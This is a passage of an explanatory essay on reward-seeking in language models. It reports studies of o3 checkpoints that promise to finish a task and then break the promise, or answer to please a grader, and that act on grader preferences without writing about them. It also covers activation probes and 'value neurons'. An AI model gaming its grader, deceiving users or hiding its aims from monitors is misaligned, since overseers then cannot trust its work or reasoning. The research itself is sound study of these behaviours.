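### Searching in writing

Because written reasoning carries information from one forward pass to the next, a search and its objective can both appear in the text. Højmark and colleagues published an example from the late o3 checkpoint on the promise test, after it had learned that the grader rewards task completion. The model considered admitting that it could not finish the task honestly. It predicted that the tests would then fail and the grader would mark the attempt as a failure, so it decided to make the promise and break it. The text shows the model predicting the outcome of one option, judging that outcome by what the grader would reward, and choosing another option.

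In another example, a user asked for a random odd number, but the prompt also contained a stray block of data describing a grader that rewards even numbers. The model reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and answered 4. The researchers picked these examples because they were striking, so the examples don't show how often models reason this way.

Developers can also set such a goal through the prompt. Højmark and colleagues checked their method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b. To produce these versions, they first wrote system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a task. Each prompt told the same model to act on behalf of either the user, the grader or leadership. They kept only the runs in which the model's final action matched the instruction, so the experiment does not measure how reliably a prompt sets the goal.

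They then removed the instruction from these runs, had the model rewrite its reasoning as though pleasing that authority were its own goal, and trained it on the result. This moved the goal from the prompt into the weights. An experimenter could previously change the goal by editing a sentence in the prompt, but the trained model pursued it without that sentence, so deleting text from the prompt would not remove it.

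As with a goal-conditioned agent, the weights still determine whether the model adopts the goal it receives. Earlier versions of the modified gpt-oss-120b often went back to the priorities OpenAI had trained into the model, such as putting OpenAI's policies above users' requests.

The written reasoning also omits some of what drives the model. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, the early and late o3 checkpoints mentioned the grader in 30–32% of runs but took actions aimed at it in 39–42%. The model therefore acted on the grader's supposed preferences in some runs without writing about them. Models can also recognise such a test and choose the user's preference because they think an evaluator wants them to.

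### Signals inside the network

Højmark and colleagues summarise evidence about unwritten reasoning from Anthropic's reports on its own models. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, an activation monitor detected signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader, although neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one. In Claude Fable 5, probes could distinguish environments that were easier to exploit from those that were harder to exploit, and the distinction grew during training. Steering the model's activations away from its representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training.

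The steering result is the most direct evidence here that a language model uses an internal representation of its scorer. In the blog post *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark and colleagues caution that Anthropic's findings concern awareness of graders and do not directly measure reward-seeking. A model could use information about the grader to understand what a task requires while pursuing something other than the grader's approval. A stronger test would change the preference the representation encodes, for example from passing tests to writing short programs, and check whether the model skilfully pursued the new one.

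In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) looked for a more general reward signal. They trained probes to predict, before a model began its answer, whether the answer would be correct. The probes worked about as well when they read less than 1% of a layer's activations. Xu and colleagues call these activations "value neurons" because, like a value function, they estimate the chance of eventual success.

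The predictions were only moderately accurate. On average across four models and two sets of questions, the value neurons had a 67% chance of ranking a question the model would answer correctly above one it would get wrong. Ranking the questions by length was correct 62% of the time. At the end of an answer, the neurons' accuracy was mostly above 80%.

Xu and colleagues then set the top 1% of value neurons to zero in a single layer of a 7-billion-weight model. The model's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell from 75.2% to 20.3%, averaged over tests on four layers. When they zeroed the same number of random neurons, accuracy was 74.6%. They also used the second layer to compare reasoning with factual recall.

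| Test | Original accuracy | Accuracy without value neurons |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 75.2% | 37.0% |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 93.0% | 52.8% |
| ARC (science questions) | 82.2% | 66.2% |
| PopQA (factual recall) | 42.6% | 46.2% |
| EntityQuestions (factual recall) | 27.2% | 24.2% |

The contrast suggests that the neurons matter more for reasoning than for recalling facts. But a long calculation also has more steps that can fail. If zeroing the neurons spoiled one step in a hundred, it would spoil 1% of one-step answers and about 63% of hundred-step answers. Zeroing value neurons also did the least damage to mathematics in the second layer, so the results for factual recall might have been worse in another layer.

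Xu and colleagues describe their causal evidence as preliminary. Some of the neurons they selected may have unusually large activations, and zeroing those could disrupt the network for reasons unrelated to reward. The value neurons also predict whether the model will succeed, which a model could do whatever its goal. These neurons are therefore more like the value output of Leela's chess network than a component that specifies the goal.

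The researchers also looked for neurons that track whether each new paragraph of reasoning improves the chance of success. They define the change as

δ = γV(after the paragraph) − V(before it)

where V is the estimated chance of reaching the right answer and γ is the discount factor. They call the neurons that predict δ "dopamine neurons", after the brain cells that respond when a reward is larger or smaller than expected.

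They then used this signal to guide a search. At each paragraph break, the model wrote four possible continuations, the probe scored them, and the system kept the best one. Across three models, this solved 72.3% of the mathematics problems on average, compared with 66.1% when the system chose a continuation at random. The researchers also tried scoring continuations by how much more probable they were under the trained model than under the original model, the method that recovers the reward in the essay example. This solved 63.5%, less than choosing at random.

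The dopamine neurons therefore contain useful information about which line of reasoning to follow. But Xu and colleagues supplied the probe that reads the signal and the search that compares the probe's scores, which together turned the signal into a designated objective. The improvement doesn't show that the model compares possible steps this way when it writes on its own.
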